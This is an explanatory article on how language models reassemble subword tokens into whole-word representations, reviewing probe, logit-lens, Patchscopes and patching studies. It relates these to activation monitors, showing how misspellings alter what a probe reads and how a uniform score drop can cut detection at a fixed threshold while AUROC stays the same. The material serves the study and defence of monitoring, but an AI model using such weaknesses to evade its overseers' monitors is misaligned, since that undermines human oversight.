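# How language models reassemble word meaning from fragmented tokens, and what this means for monitors that read activations

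## Tokens, layers and the tools used to look inside

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that predict how a text continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks, and the network works only with those. The tokenizer often splits words where no reader would, so the network has to combine a word's fragments into one representation of the word. Researchers call this process detokenization. It matters for AI safety because some monitors check a model's internal state for problems instead of its text, and when a word is misspelt, the network builds that state from different fragments.

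### How a tokenizer cuts a word

The usual method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. Translation systems of the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no entry for any other word. BPE starts from single characters instead. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so the tokenizer's builder sets the vocabulary size by choosing the number of merges.

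In the toy example that Sennrich and colleagues give, the training text is four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of a word. The first four merges each join a pair that occurs twice in those words. To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. Here is what happens to "lower", which the training text does not contain:

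| Merge | "lower" after the merge |
|---|---|
| none yet | l o w e r · |
| r and · become r· | l o w e r· |
| l and o become lo | lo w e r· |
| lo and w become low | low e r· |
| e and r· become er· | low er· |

The result is two sensible tokens, which is partly luck, because BPE merges depend only on frequency. A common word gets enough merges to become a single token, while a rare word runs out of merges partway and stays in pieces, whether or not they match its prefix, root and suffix. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Here "un" is a prefix, but "h" could begin thousands of words and "appiness" is not an English word.

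Today's tokenizers have larger vocabularies but work in much the same way. Most current open models use either a version of BPE that starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it can encode any string, or a similar tokenizer that falls back to bytes for text its vocabulary doesn't cover. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. A larger vocabulary can hold more whole words, but tokenizers still split names, technical terms and misspellings into pieces.

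A BPE tokenizer always splits the same text into the same tokens. This default split is called the canonical tokenization, but many other token sequences spell the same string. For example, "cat" could also be split into "c" and "at". The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). Experimenters use these alternatives to give a model an unusual split of a word without changing its letters.

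A typing error changes the letters in a word, and so can change which merges apply. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but adding a third "s" splits it into "ass" and "sembly", so the two spellings have no token in common. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those which keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to such errors. A typo such as "doctro" for "doctor" breaks a familiar token into an unfamiliar combination, whereas the split changes less if the tokenizer already uses small pieces.

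### One token's way through the network

When a text ends in "unhappiness", split into the three pieces above, the network starts processing the last piece, "appiness", by looking up its embedding. This is a vector, or list of numbers, that the network learned for that vocabulary entry. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the vector has 4,096 numbers. At this point it depends only on the token, so it would be the same whatever text came before.

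The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. There is one such vector for every token position. A layer makes two additions to it, first from attention and then from a feed-forward layer, also known as an MLP. Leaving out a rescaling step, a vector *h* that enters a layer changes as follows:

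$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. The first formula is slightly abbreviated, because Attn also uses the vectors at earlier positions. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head gives every available position a weight, with the weights summing to one, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current vector. The feed-forward layer applies the same nonlinear transformation to each vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes this layer's usual role as transforming features and retrieving stored knowledge.

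After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The vector at "appiness" must therefore end up predicting what follows the word. Training does not require a description of "unhappiness" along the way, so if one appears in the middle layers, it is because it helps with the prediction.

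Language models of this kind use causal attention, so each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. The vector at "un" is therefore the same whatever comes next, while the vector at "h" can combine "un" and "h". Of the word's three positions, only the last has access to the whole word, and that is where Kaplan and colleagues found whole-word representations. Positions after the word can also use information from it. Reading a word out of a model therefore requires choosing both a layer and a token position (the read position) from which to take the vector.

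Layer numbers start at zero unless a study counts otherwise, so the residual stream after layer 0 already contains the output of one complete layer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) states this explicitly. Two studies that seem to disagree by one layer may just be numbering layers differently. An "activation" is any internal vector the model computes, most often the residual stream at one layer and position.

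### Reading an activation

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. It needs labelled examples, such as activations from harmful and harmless requests, and learns a weight for each number in the activation vector. The score for a new activation is the weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. They may not contain the labelled property itself. For example, a probe for parts of speech can do well by using word frequency, which correlates with them. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. A low score does not prove that the property is absent, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often interpret it that way. The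 information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from the middle of the network, as if computation had stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring vocabulary entries. In early layers the list is often gibberish because the vectors are not yet in the format the matrix requires; a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. A more basic obstacle for detokenization is that the lens can list only vocabulary entries, and "unhappiness" is not one. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used it on single-token words that they had split artificially. They also replaced the unembedding matrix with the input embeddings, because they wanted to identify the current word rather than the next one.

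For words without their own token, they used Patchscopes, a method introduced by Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024). It takes an activation from one text, inserts it into a different prompt, and lets the model continue writing. The prompt in this case was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the activation from the word's last token in place of X. Nothing else from the original text reaches the second run. If the model writes "unhappiness", the activation held enough information to produce the word, but not necessarily the finished word, because the layers after the insertion can do some of the assembly. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may process an activation poorly in a place where it would never normally occur.

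### Changing an activation

The other family of tools interferes with the computation. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, to measure what gets worse. This is crude because a component may contribute to grammar, topic and language at once, and ablation removes all of these contributions together.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with one from a second run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved version. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark.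 Both prompts are English statements about where a building stands, so patching components that deal only with English or with locations in general makes no difference. Repeating the swap for each layer and position shows where the information travels.

The direction of the swap determines what a patching experiment tests. Copying an activation from a run that works into a run that fails tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether the original activation is *necessary*, and neither result implies the other. If two components can each do a job alone, spoiling one changes nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it has no role. Models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up about 70% of the effect that an ablation had removed. A patching result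 also covers only the contrast between the chosen prompts, so it can miss components that behave the same way on both.

### Information that is present and information the model uses

A probe can show that information is present in an activation, but showing that the model uses it requires intervening on the activation and checking whether the output changes. There is good evidence that information a probe can find often isn't used by the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on it.

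A probe can miss information that a model uses, or detect information that the model does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines an image model that counts objects. In the model's middle layers, swapping the activation of a single object between two images could change the count, although a probe read the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, the probe read the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping had no effect. The study used one small model and synthetic pictures of black squares and rectangles, so it shows that this mismatch can occur but not how common it is.

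*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, breaking those activations down into thousands of separate features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Ranking the features on one half of the data and testing them on the other narrowed the gap, with shared features flipping 12% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore do influence the model's answers, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

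An activation monitor, a probe that flags inputs or behaviour while a model is running, can be useful even if the model doesn't act on the signal the probe reads. But that signal may only correlate with what the monitor is supposed to detect, and the correlation may vanish when the wording changes. Claims about how a model builds a word need interventions to test whether the model uses the signal.

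### Scoring a detector

Two measures come up whenever someone compares monitors. Suppose a probe gives these scores to fourteen prompts, with higher meaning more suspicious:

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| 4 harmful | 19, 16, 14, 8 |
| 10 harmless | 18, 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. The four harmful and ten harmless prompts here make 40 pairs. The harmful score of 19 is higher than all ten harmless scores, 16 and 14 are each higher than nine, and 8 is higher than eight. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 36 of the 40 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

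AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of harmful prompts the monitor flags when its threshold is set to wrongly flag a chosen share of harmless ones. With a threshold of 13, the probe wrongly flags one harmless prompt in ten and catches three of the four harmful ones, so its detection rate is 75% at a 10% false-alarm rate. To avoid all false alarms, the threshold has to rise above 18, where the probe catches one of the four harmful prompts. The AUROC is 0.90 in both cases. Low false-alarm rates are usually the relevant ones, because even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless daily messages.

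The difference matters especially for misspelt text. If typing errors lowered all fourteen scores by 4, the order would not change and neither would the AUROC. But with the threshold still at 13, the probe would catch only one of the four harmful prompts and still raise its one false alarm.

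## Evidence that whole words form inside the model

### Neurons that respond to multi-token words

The first signs came from single neurons. A neuron here is one of the thousands of intermediate values that a feed-forward layer computes, and it "fires", or takes a high value, when the layer's input matches a certain pattern. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term "detokenization" to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues described early-layer neurons that respond to split words. These neurons fired on the last token of a word, such as "arian" when the tokenizer had split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". Others fired on the last token of a famous name, a compound word or a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. Neurons in late layers had the opposite role. One fired on "st" and raised the probability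 of "rag", which helps the model write "straggler" piece by piece.

Elhage and colleagues had built these models to make single neurons easier to interpret. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in Pythia, an ordinary family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They picked 21 expressions that mean something different from their separate words, such as "prime factors" and "social security". The tokenizer doesn't split these words, but as with "un", "h" and "appiness", the meaning belongs to the combination.

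For each two-word expression, researchers searched for neurons that fire when the two words appear together but not when either word is paired with a different one. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly. In a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated expressions. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant".

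A model could hardly give each expression its own neuron. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and the smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of neurons detect these expressions instead. For example, three neurons in one layer all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other things, but these mostly differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. Packing many features into few neurons this way is called superposition. It suits word recognition because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, so the model never has to represent two of them there at once.

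These results are correlations from a small set of expressions. Kamoda and colleagues found a different kind of evidence in the weights of GPT-2, without running the model on any text. They calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would attend to every other token in the first layer. For "iens", the top match in two heads was "sap", as in "sapiens", and for "tarian", the top match in one head was "Liber". Because these pairings are in the weights, they don't depend on which test sentences a researcher chose.

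### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues looked beyond selected neurons and first tested whether a model's activations differ between real words and nonsense made of the same fragments. From a collection of books, they took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens. To make nonwords, they shuffled the tokens between words but kept each in a position where it normally occurs. For example, the "ing" of "directing" could end a nonword but not begin one. The nonwords therefore had similar fragments to the real words in similar positions, but in different combinations.

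The classifier compared the activation at the last token of each test item with those of the training examples, then labeled the item by a majority vote of the four most similar examples. In the first layers of Llama 2-7B, its accuracy was close to chance (50%). Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% in layer 13, and fell slightly after layer 20. Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed the same pattern.

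The fragments of a real word often occur together in ordinary text, while shuffled fragments rarely do, so the classifier might be detecting common token combinations rather than words. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, such as the "h" in "unhappiness". The pair "un" and "h" occurs at least as often as the whole word does, so if common combinations were enough, the classifier should have done about as well there. Its accuracy was 61%, which is 28 points lower than in the original test. The researchers had to leave out two-token words, which made up 53% of the set, so this classifier had less than half the data, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

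The control therefore shows that a familiar run of fragments produces the signal only if it forms a complete word. It doesn't show that the activation identifies the word, because a signal that only marks a complete sequence as familiar would give the same result. The classifier's mistakes fit that explanation, since it often rejected rare and complex words, such as "Unitarianism", and accepted nonwords that look like real ones, such as "nonwith". But wordlike spelling alone isn't enough to make it accept a nonword. When Kaplan and colleagues tested it on a published set of nonwords that linguists had designed to look plausible to people, it distinguished them from real words even more accurately.

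### Reading the word from its last token

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the activation identifies the word by taking words that have their own token and splitting them into fragments, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave the model the fragments after 100 tokens of the original Wikipedia text, then applied their version of the logit lens to the last fragment. The test succeeds only if "cats" matches the activation at "ts" better than any other entry in the vocabulary of about 32,000.

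In Llama 2-7B, the success rate was high from layer 8 and peaked at more than 80% in layer 15. It then fell, possibly because later layers shift to predicting the next token. For 93.2% of the words, the right entry came first in at least one layer. This measure is more lenient because it gives each word many chances, but lucky hits should be rare with so many entries to choose from. Removing the preceding text, which might have given the word away, lowered the rates only slightly, so the fragments themselves supply most of the information. The test also succeeded on misspelt words, though much less often.

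Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to measure how often Llama 2-7B could correctly repeat words that the tokenizer itself splits. Given one activation vector from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases. It had never received such a vector as input during training, and it had to produce several tokens from it in the right order. Counting success from any layer raises the figure to 77.4%.

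Patchscopes works best at layers 5 to 7, and the logit lens at layer 15. This gap is better read as a difference between the tools than as evidence that naturally split words come together sooner. The logit lens works only when a vector already resembles the whole word's vocabulary entry, whereas Patchscopes can work on a partly assembled word.

### The fragments fade

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested the last token's vector, which may come to represent the whole word, and found that it does not keep a record of the fragments.

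Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a token from an activation: one set for the token at the current position, others for the tokens one, two or three places earlier, and another for the next token. They trained separate probes for every layer of Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B, using 428,000 tokens of mixed text and not singling out words or names. They then tested the probes on the names in about 5,000 factual statements that each model could complete correctly, and on words from 500 Wikipedia articles.

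At most positions, information about the current and earlier tokens fades gradually through the network. At the last token of a multi-token name such as "Star Wars", or of a split word, this information drops steeply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues place the drop at around layer 10 and call it token erasure. At one-token names, the probes could still identify the preceding token in nearly 100% of cases. The first and middle tokens of longer names also showed much less fading than the last.

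A lack of names in the training data probably does not explain why the probes failed on the last tokens of names, because they should then have failed on the first and middle tokens too. Feucht and colleagues also found that names and other test sequences occurred at similar rates in the probes' training data. The erasure remained after they removed the few sequences that occurred often.

### A vocabulary read from what fades

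Feucht and colleagues next turned the observation round. If erasure marks the end of a unit, then looking for erasure in ordinary text should reveal which units the model uses. They defined an erasure score for any sequence of *n* tokens running from position *p* to position *q*:

$$\psi = \frac{\sum_{t=p}^{q}\bigl[s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\bigr] + \delta(q,0)}{2n+1}$$

A probe reads the activation at position *t* and assigns a probability to the correct token *i* places away, and δ(*t*, *i*) is how much that probability falls between layer 1 and layer 9. The sign *s* is +1 if the token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the start. Drops for tokens inside the sequence therefore raise the score, and drops for earlier tokens lower it. Dividing by the number of terms keeps long sequences from having an advantage.

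In "go to Calgary", the tokenizer splits the city's name into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The drops in this table are invented, and the last two columns show how they count towards the scores of the full name and its second half.

| Position read | Token to name | Drop | "Cal g ary" | "g ary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| ary | g | 0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| ary | Cal | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
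| g | Cal | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| g | to | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cal | to | −0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Cal | go | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| **Score** | | | 2.5 / 7 = 0.36 | 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 |

The full name, "Calgary", scores higher than its parts because the activation at "ary" has lost both "Cal" and "g". A program scores every possible sequence in a document this way, keeps the highest-scoring one, then keeps the next highest that doesn't overlap with those already kept, and continues until it has divided up the whole text. It then lists the sequences of two or more tokens that appear more than once.

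From the 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2-7B. Many are words or names, such as "intermittently", "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota". But measured against known words and names, only about 31% of the entries are split words and another 14% are names, so 55% are neither. The list also contains only 1.6% of the split words in the articles, partly because the method can't include a word that occurs only once.

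The result is worse for Llama 3-8B, where only 5% of the about 900 sequences on the list are words or names. Feucht and colleagues point out that this model's vocabulary is four times as large, so more words already have their own token, and the units it still has to assemble may be longer. The list includes "Gold medalists" and "by per capita income", which could be such units, but also "order of the NK", which looks like a mistake. No correct list of a model's internal units exists for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the odd entries are errors. The fading appears in both models, but the score built on it is too unreliable to provide an inventory of either model's internal units.

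### How the two findings fit together

In Llama 2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues found that a representation of the whole word forms at the word's last token, and Feucht and colleagues found that information about its fragments fades at the same token, in overlapping layers. Patchscopes reads the whole word best from activations in layers 5 to 7, where the fragments are becoming harder to read, and the logit lens starts to find whole words at around layer 8. The natural interpretation is that a representation of the word replaces the representations of its fragments.

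"Erasure" is probably too strong a word, because much of the information survives. Patchscopes shows that the model can write out all the fragments of "unhappiness" from the vector at "appiness" alone. It seems that the vector no longer encodes the fragments and their order in a form that a weighted sum can read, but still identifies a word that later layers can spell.

The two studies used different samples of words, so their results don't show that the words whose fragments fade are the same ones that Patchscopes can decode. If a single process causes both effects, strong fading should predict successful decoding for individual words. Neither study used an intervention to test whether the two effects are linked. Fading might accompany assembly without being part of it, for instance because facts about a familiar name crowd out the vector's earlier contents.

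*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes several model families for the identity and grammatical form of words, reads every split word at its last token and cites Kaplan and colleagues in support. The layer also matters for an activation monitor, because a probe on the first layers receives mostly fragments, which change when the word is split differently, while one on the middle layers receives something closer to the whole word, provided that the model has assembled it.

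### Fused vectors as new vocabulary entries

Repeating a word is a narrow test of whether a vector contains it. A harder test is to add the vector to the model's vocabulary and see whether the model can read and write ordinary text with it. Engineers also want to expand vocabularies this way because text with fewer tokens takes less compute to process.

Kaplan and colleagues did this for Llama 2-7B by taking each word's vector from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could decode the word. Vectors inside the network have a different format from input embeddings, so they used the tokens already in the vocabulary to learn a conversion for each layer. The conversion is a rotation, which keeps all distances between vectors the same. A second conversion produced the entry that the model needs to output the word. Finally, they kept the model's own weights fixed and trained a small correction,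 shared by all the new entries, for up to half an hour on one graphics processor.

For comparison, they ran the same procedure on new entries that started as the average of the fragments' embeddings. The table shows the share of all tokens in the text that the model predicted correctly as the next token.

| Text | Original vocabulary | Added entries from averages | Added entries from fused vectors |
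|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

With fused vectors, the model performed almost as well as before on texts that were 10.5% to 14.5% shorter in tokens. The averaged entries had the same correction training, so the difference between fused and averaged entries comes from the starting vectors. The expanded model was slightly worse at predicting the new words. On English Wikipedia, the original model correctly predicted their first fragment 32.2% of the time, while the expanded model predicted either that fragment or the new token 28.4% of the time. The fused vectors therefore work well as inputs but somewhat less well as outputs, which makes sense for vectors that form while the model is reading.

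*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in fourteen languages on a newer and larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Languages in non-Latin scripts need new entries most. Odia, for example, which is spoken in eastern India, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. In several of these languages, fused vectors beat the other ways of creating entries by around 20 points on tests of topic classification and reading comprehension. But simple averages did best in languages with Latin script, and fused vectors did poorly in languages that the model does not officially support.

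The result for Latin script seems to contradict the English results of Kaplan and colleagues, where averages did clearly worse. The most likely explanation is that Mehta and colleagues then trained the entries directly, so a mediocre starting point could improve, while Kaplan and colleagues allowed only one correction shared by all entries. Averages may also start out better in Latin script, where fragments are often several letters long and carry some meaning. In Odia a fragment may be a single byte of a character, and an average of bytes carries almost no information about the word. This second explanation is a guess, but it would account for fused vectors helping most where the fragments are least informative.

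Mehta and colleagues also found that models can assemble words in stages. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes could already decode "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and the full name at the last token in the fifth layer. The same happened in several languages, including English and Gujarati. Adding such partial words to the vocabulary, as well as whole words, produced two to three times as many new entries and, for Burmese, saved up to three times as many tokens. Performance on reading comprehension and topic classification dropped slightly in some languages, but not in Gujarati, Hindi or Serbian.

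### What the "inner lexicon" explains

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a language model has an inner lexicon, a store of known words that goes beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. They use the term loosely, because the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer, unlike a table with one row per word. They argue that feed-forward layers supply these vectors, partly because removing particular outputs of those layers stopped the word from appearing.

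Some words can't be worked out from their tokens by general rules, so the model must have learned something about those particular combinations. Rules would be enough for "eating", split into "eat" and "ing". But Llama 2's tokenizer splits "patrolling", an example from Feucht and colleagues, into "pat" and "rolling", and neither patting nor rolling has anything to do with guards on their rounds. The results with nonwords are also evidence against the idea that the model stores no words and builds each one from its parts by general rules. Such rules should work on any fragments, but the middle layers clearly process real combinations differently.

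If the model has a lexicon, it should also recognize words better when it has seen them more often in training. In the vocabulary experiment, Patchscopes could decode 72.9% of the split words from English Wikipedia, 58.3% of those from biomedical abstracts and 16.0% of those from Arabic Wikipedia. This order is consistent with the prediction, since Llama 2-7B learned mostly from English. The word classifier also rejected some rare words. But these studies did not test the prediction directly by counting how often each word occurs in the training data. The order could also arise because technical and Arabic words tend to have more fragments, so the model has to assemble more pieces and then write more of them without a mistake.

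Some of the units that Mehta and colleagues decoded are English words, such as "lay", but many are only the beginnings of words. The researchers conclude that the lexicon is compositional, with smaller units serving as steps towards larger ones. This makes the distinction between storing words and building them by rule less clear, because a model could store frequent pieces of many sizes and also learn ways to join them. Whether a given word is "in" the lexicon would then not always have a yes-or-no answer.

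It is therefore unclear why Llama 2-7B never repeated 22.6% of split words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the lexicon. The words may also be present in a form that stops working when moved to another prompt, or the model may leave them spread over several positions and use the fragments when needed. A repetition with one wrong letter also counts as a failure. Model quality plays some part, since Llama 3-8B and Yi-6B could decode a larger share of words, and Mehta and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally yielded more usable units. These results don't show whether a model misunderstands the words it can't repeat, because Kaplan and colleagues did not separately test Llama 2-7B's understanding of them.

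The distinction matters for a probe on the last token. If the model spreads a word over several positions, it may still represent the word's full meaning, even though the probe reads only part of it. If assembly has failed, both the model and the probe have only fragments. Busigin and Pinter have since trained a probe to predict from early-layer activations whether assembly succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97, so it is becoming possible to sort individual words into these groups.

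## How attention and feed-forward layers combine two fragments

Probes and Patchscopes can show that a whole word has formed at its last token, but not which parts of the network formed it. Busigin and Pinter looked for those parts by intervening on the computation, mainly with two-token words in Llama 2-7B. They found that most of the word's formation happens in layer 1, the second of the model's 32 layers. Attention there copies information about the first fragment to the position of the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last fragment. They found the same two steps in longer words and in eleven other models. Researchers disagree about whether the feed-forward step retrieves a stored word or computes one from the fragments.

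### Scoring how well a word comes together

Busigin and Pinter started from 8,933 English words that have their own token in Llama 2's vocabulary, and split them in two in every way the vocabulary allows. "Table", for example, can become "ta" and "ble". The model can then process the same word both intact and in pieces. If it reassembles the word from the pieces, the vector at "ble" should end up close to the vector at "table".

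Their score, canonicity, measures this closeness with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{intact}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{intact}} \rVert}$$

Here $h_{\text{split}}$ is the residual stream after layer 30 at the last fragment, and $h_{\text{intact}}$ is the same at the intact word. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Layer 30 is late enough for the result to have settled, but comes before the final layer, which reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

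To check that similar vectors lead to similar predictions, Busigin and Pinter also compared the model's next-token predictions for split and intact words. The most likely next token was the same in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), but in only 24% among the lowest fifth (0.65 on average). Of all 32 layers, layer 30 was also where similarity best tracked the difference between the two sets of predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.86.

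A low score can mean that the model treats the last fragment as the start of a new word. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts words such as "technology", as it does after the intact word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". Similarly, after "show" and "n", it predicts "ights", which would complete "nights". A linguist would prefer both of these failed splits, because they separate a stem from its ending. The paper's examples come from words with unusually large differences between splits, so they don't show how often such splits fail.

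Canonicity requires an intact version of the word, so it can't be calculated for words like "unhappiness", which the model always receives in pieces. It also treats the model's usual vector for a word as the only correct one, so a different but equally useful representation of a split word would score as a partial failure.

### Pairs that isolate one component

Assembly depends on both fragments and requires both attention and feed-forward layers. To separate the two fragments' influences, Busigin and Pinter paired words that share one fragment. In each pair, one split is at least 0.30 higher in canonicity than the other.

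| Shared fragment | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity | Pairs of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last ("or") | po + or | 0.91 | err + or | 0.48 | 6,409 |
| first ("fo") | fo + lder | 0.94 | fo + od | 0.51 | 6,254 |

In a pair like poor/error, both words end in the token "or", so the last position starts with the same embedding in both runs. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so they can't create a difference there on their own. Attention first has to bring in information about "po" or "err".

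In a pair like folder/food, the vector at "fo" is the same in both runs at every layer, because a position can't receive information from later ones. Attention can therefore copy the same information from the first fragment in both runs. If the model reassembles one word but not the other, the cause must be the last fragment and how the model processes it.

This argument could fail if a head gave "fo" more weight when the current token is "lder" than when it is "od", because it would then add something different in each run. Busigin and Pinter checked this by comparing the outputs of layer 1 attention. The cosine similarity between outputs averaged 0.95 for pairs like folder/food, compared with 0.74 for words with different first fragments. The design therefore holds up well, though the outputs are not identical.

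### Attention copies the first fragment

For the poor/error pairs, Busigin and Pinter tested whether one component's output can turn "error" into "poor". They patched that component's output at the last position from "po or" into "err or", then measured the similarity between the patched run and the intact word "poor".

Without a patch, the failed runs have an average similarity of about 0.43 to the other word in the pair, while the successful runs reach about 0.95. Patching the output of layer 1 attention closes 53% of this gap:

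$$0.43 + 0.53 \times (0.95 - 0.43) \approx 0.71$$

Patching one vector from one layer thus moves the run slightly more than halfway from one word to the other. No other single component has as large an effect. Patching layer 0 attention has no effect, so in Llama 2-7B the last position first receives useful information about the preceding fragment in layer 1. The single-vector patch may not move the run all the way partly because it leaves "err" at the first position, where later layers can still read it.

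Attention moves information between neighbouring tokens in all text, so Busigin and Pinter tested whether the effect was specific to assembling words. They repeated the patch on 1,000 sequences of two ordinary words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no one-token version to compare against, so they scored both kinds of text by similarity to the unpatched run that supplied the activation. The patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary word pairs. Layer 1 attention therefore has a much larger role in assembling words than in processing neighbouring words generally. The control doesn't cover names or fixed expressions, which may also need assembly.

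Most of the effect comes from three of the layer's 32 heads. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, more than the 24% expected from adding the two results, so the heads must reinforce each other.

An attention head weights each position by how well that position's key vector matches the current position's query vector. It then averages the value vectors using those weights and copies the result to the current position. In the poor/error pairs, nearly all of the effect comes from the value vectors at the first fragment, and swapping queries, keys or attention weights makes almost no difference. The heads give "po" and "err" similar weight but copy different information from them.

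The information that the three heads copy is far from a finished word. On average, their output has a cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This is small but probably more than chance, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. The more the heads' combined output points towards the word, the more likely assembly is to succeed, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Busigin and Pinter describe this signal as a nudge towards the word, which the feed-forward layer then uses.

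### What directs attention to the previous fragment

In these experiments the model receives only a start marker and two fragments, so an attention head has few positions to attend to, while in normal text it may have thousands. The finding that attention weights hardly matter may partly reflect this simple setting. Explaining how a head attends to the right fragment requires other evidence.

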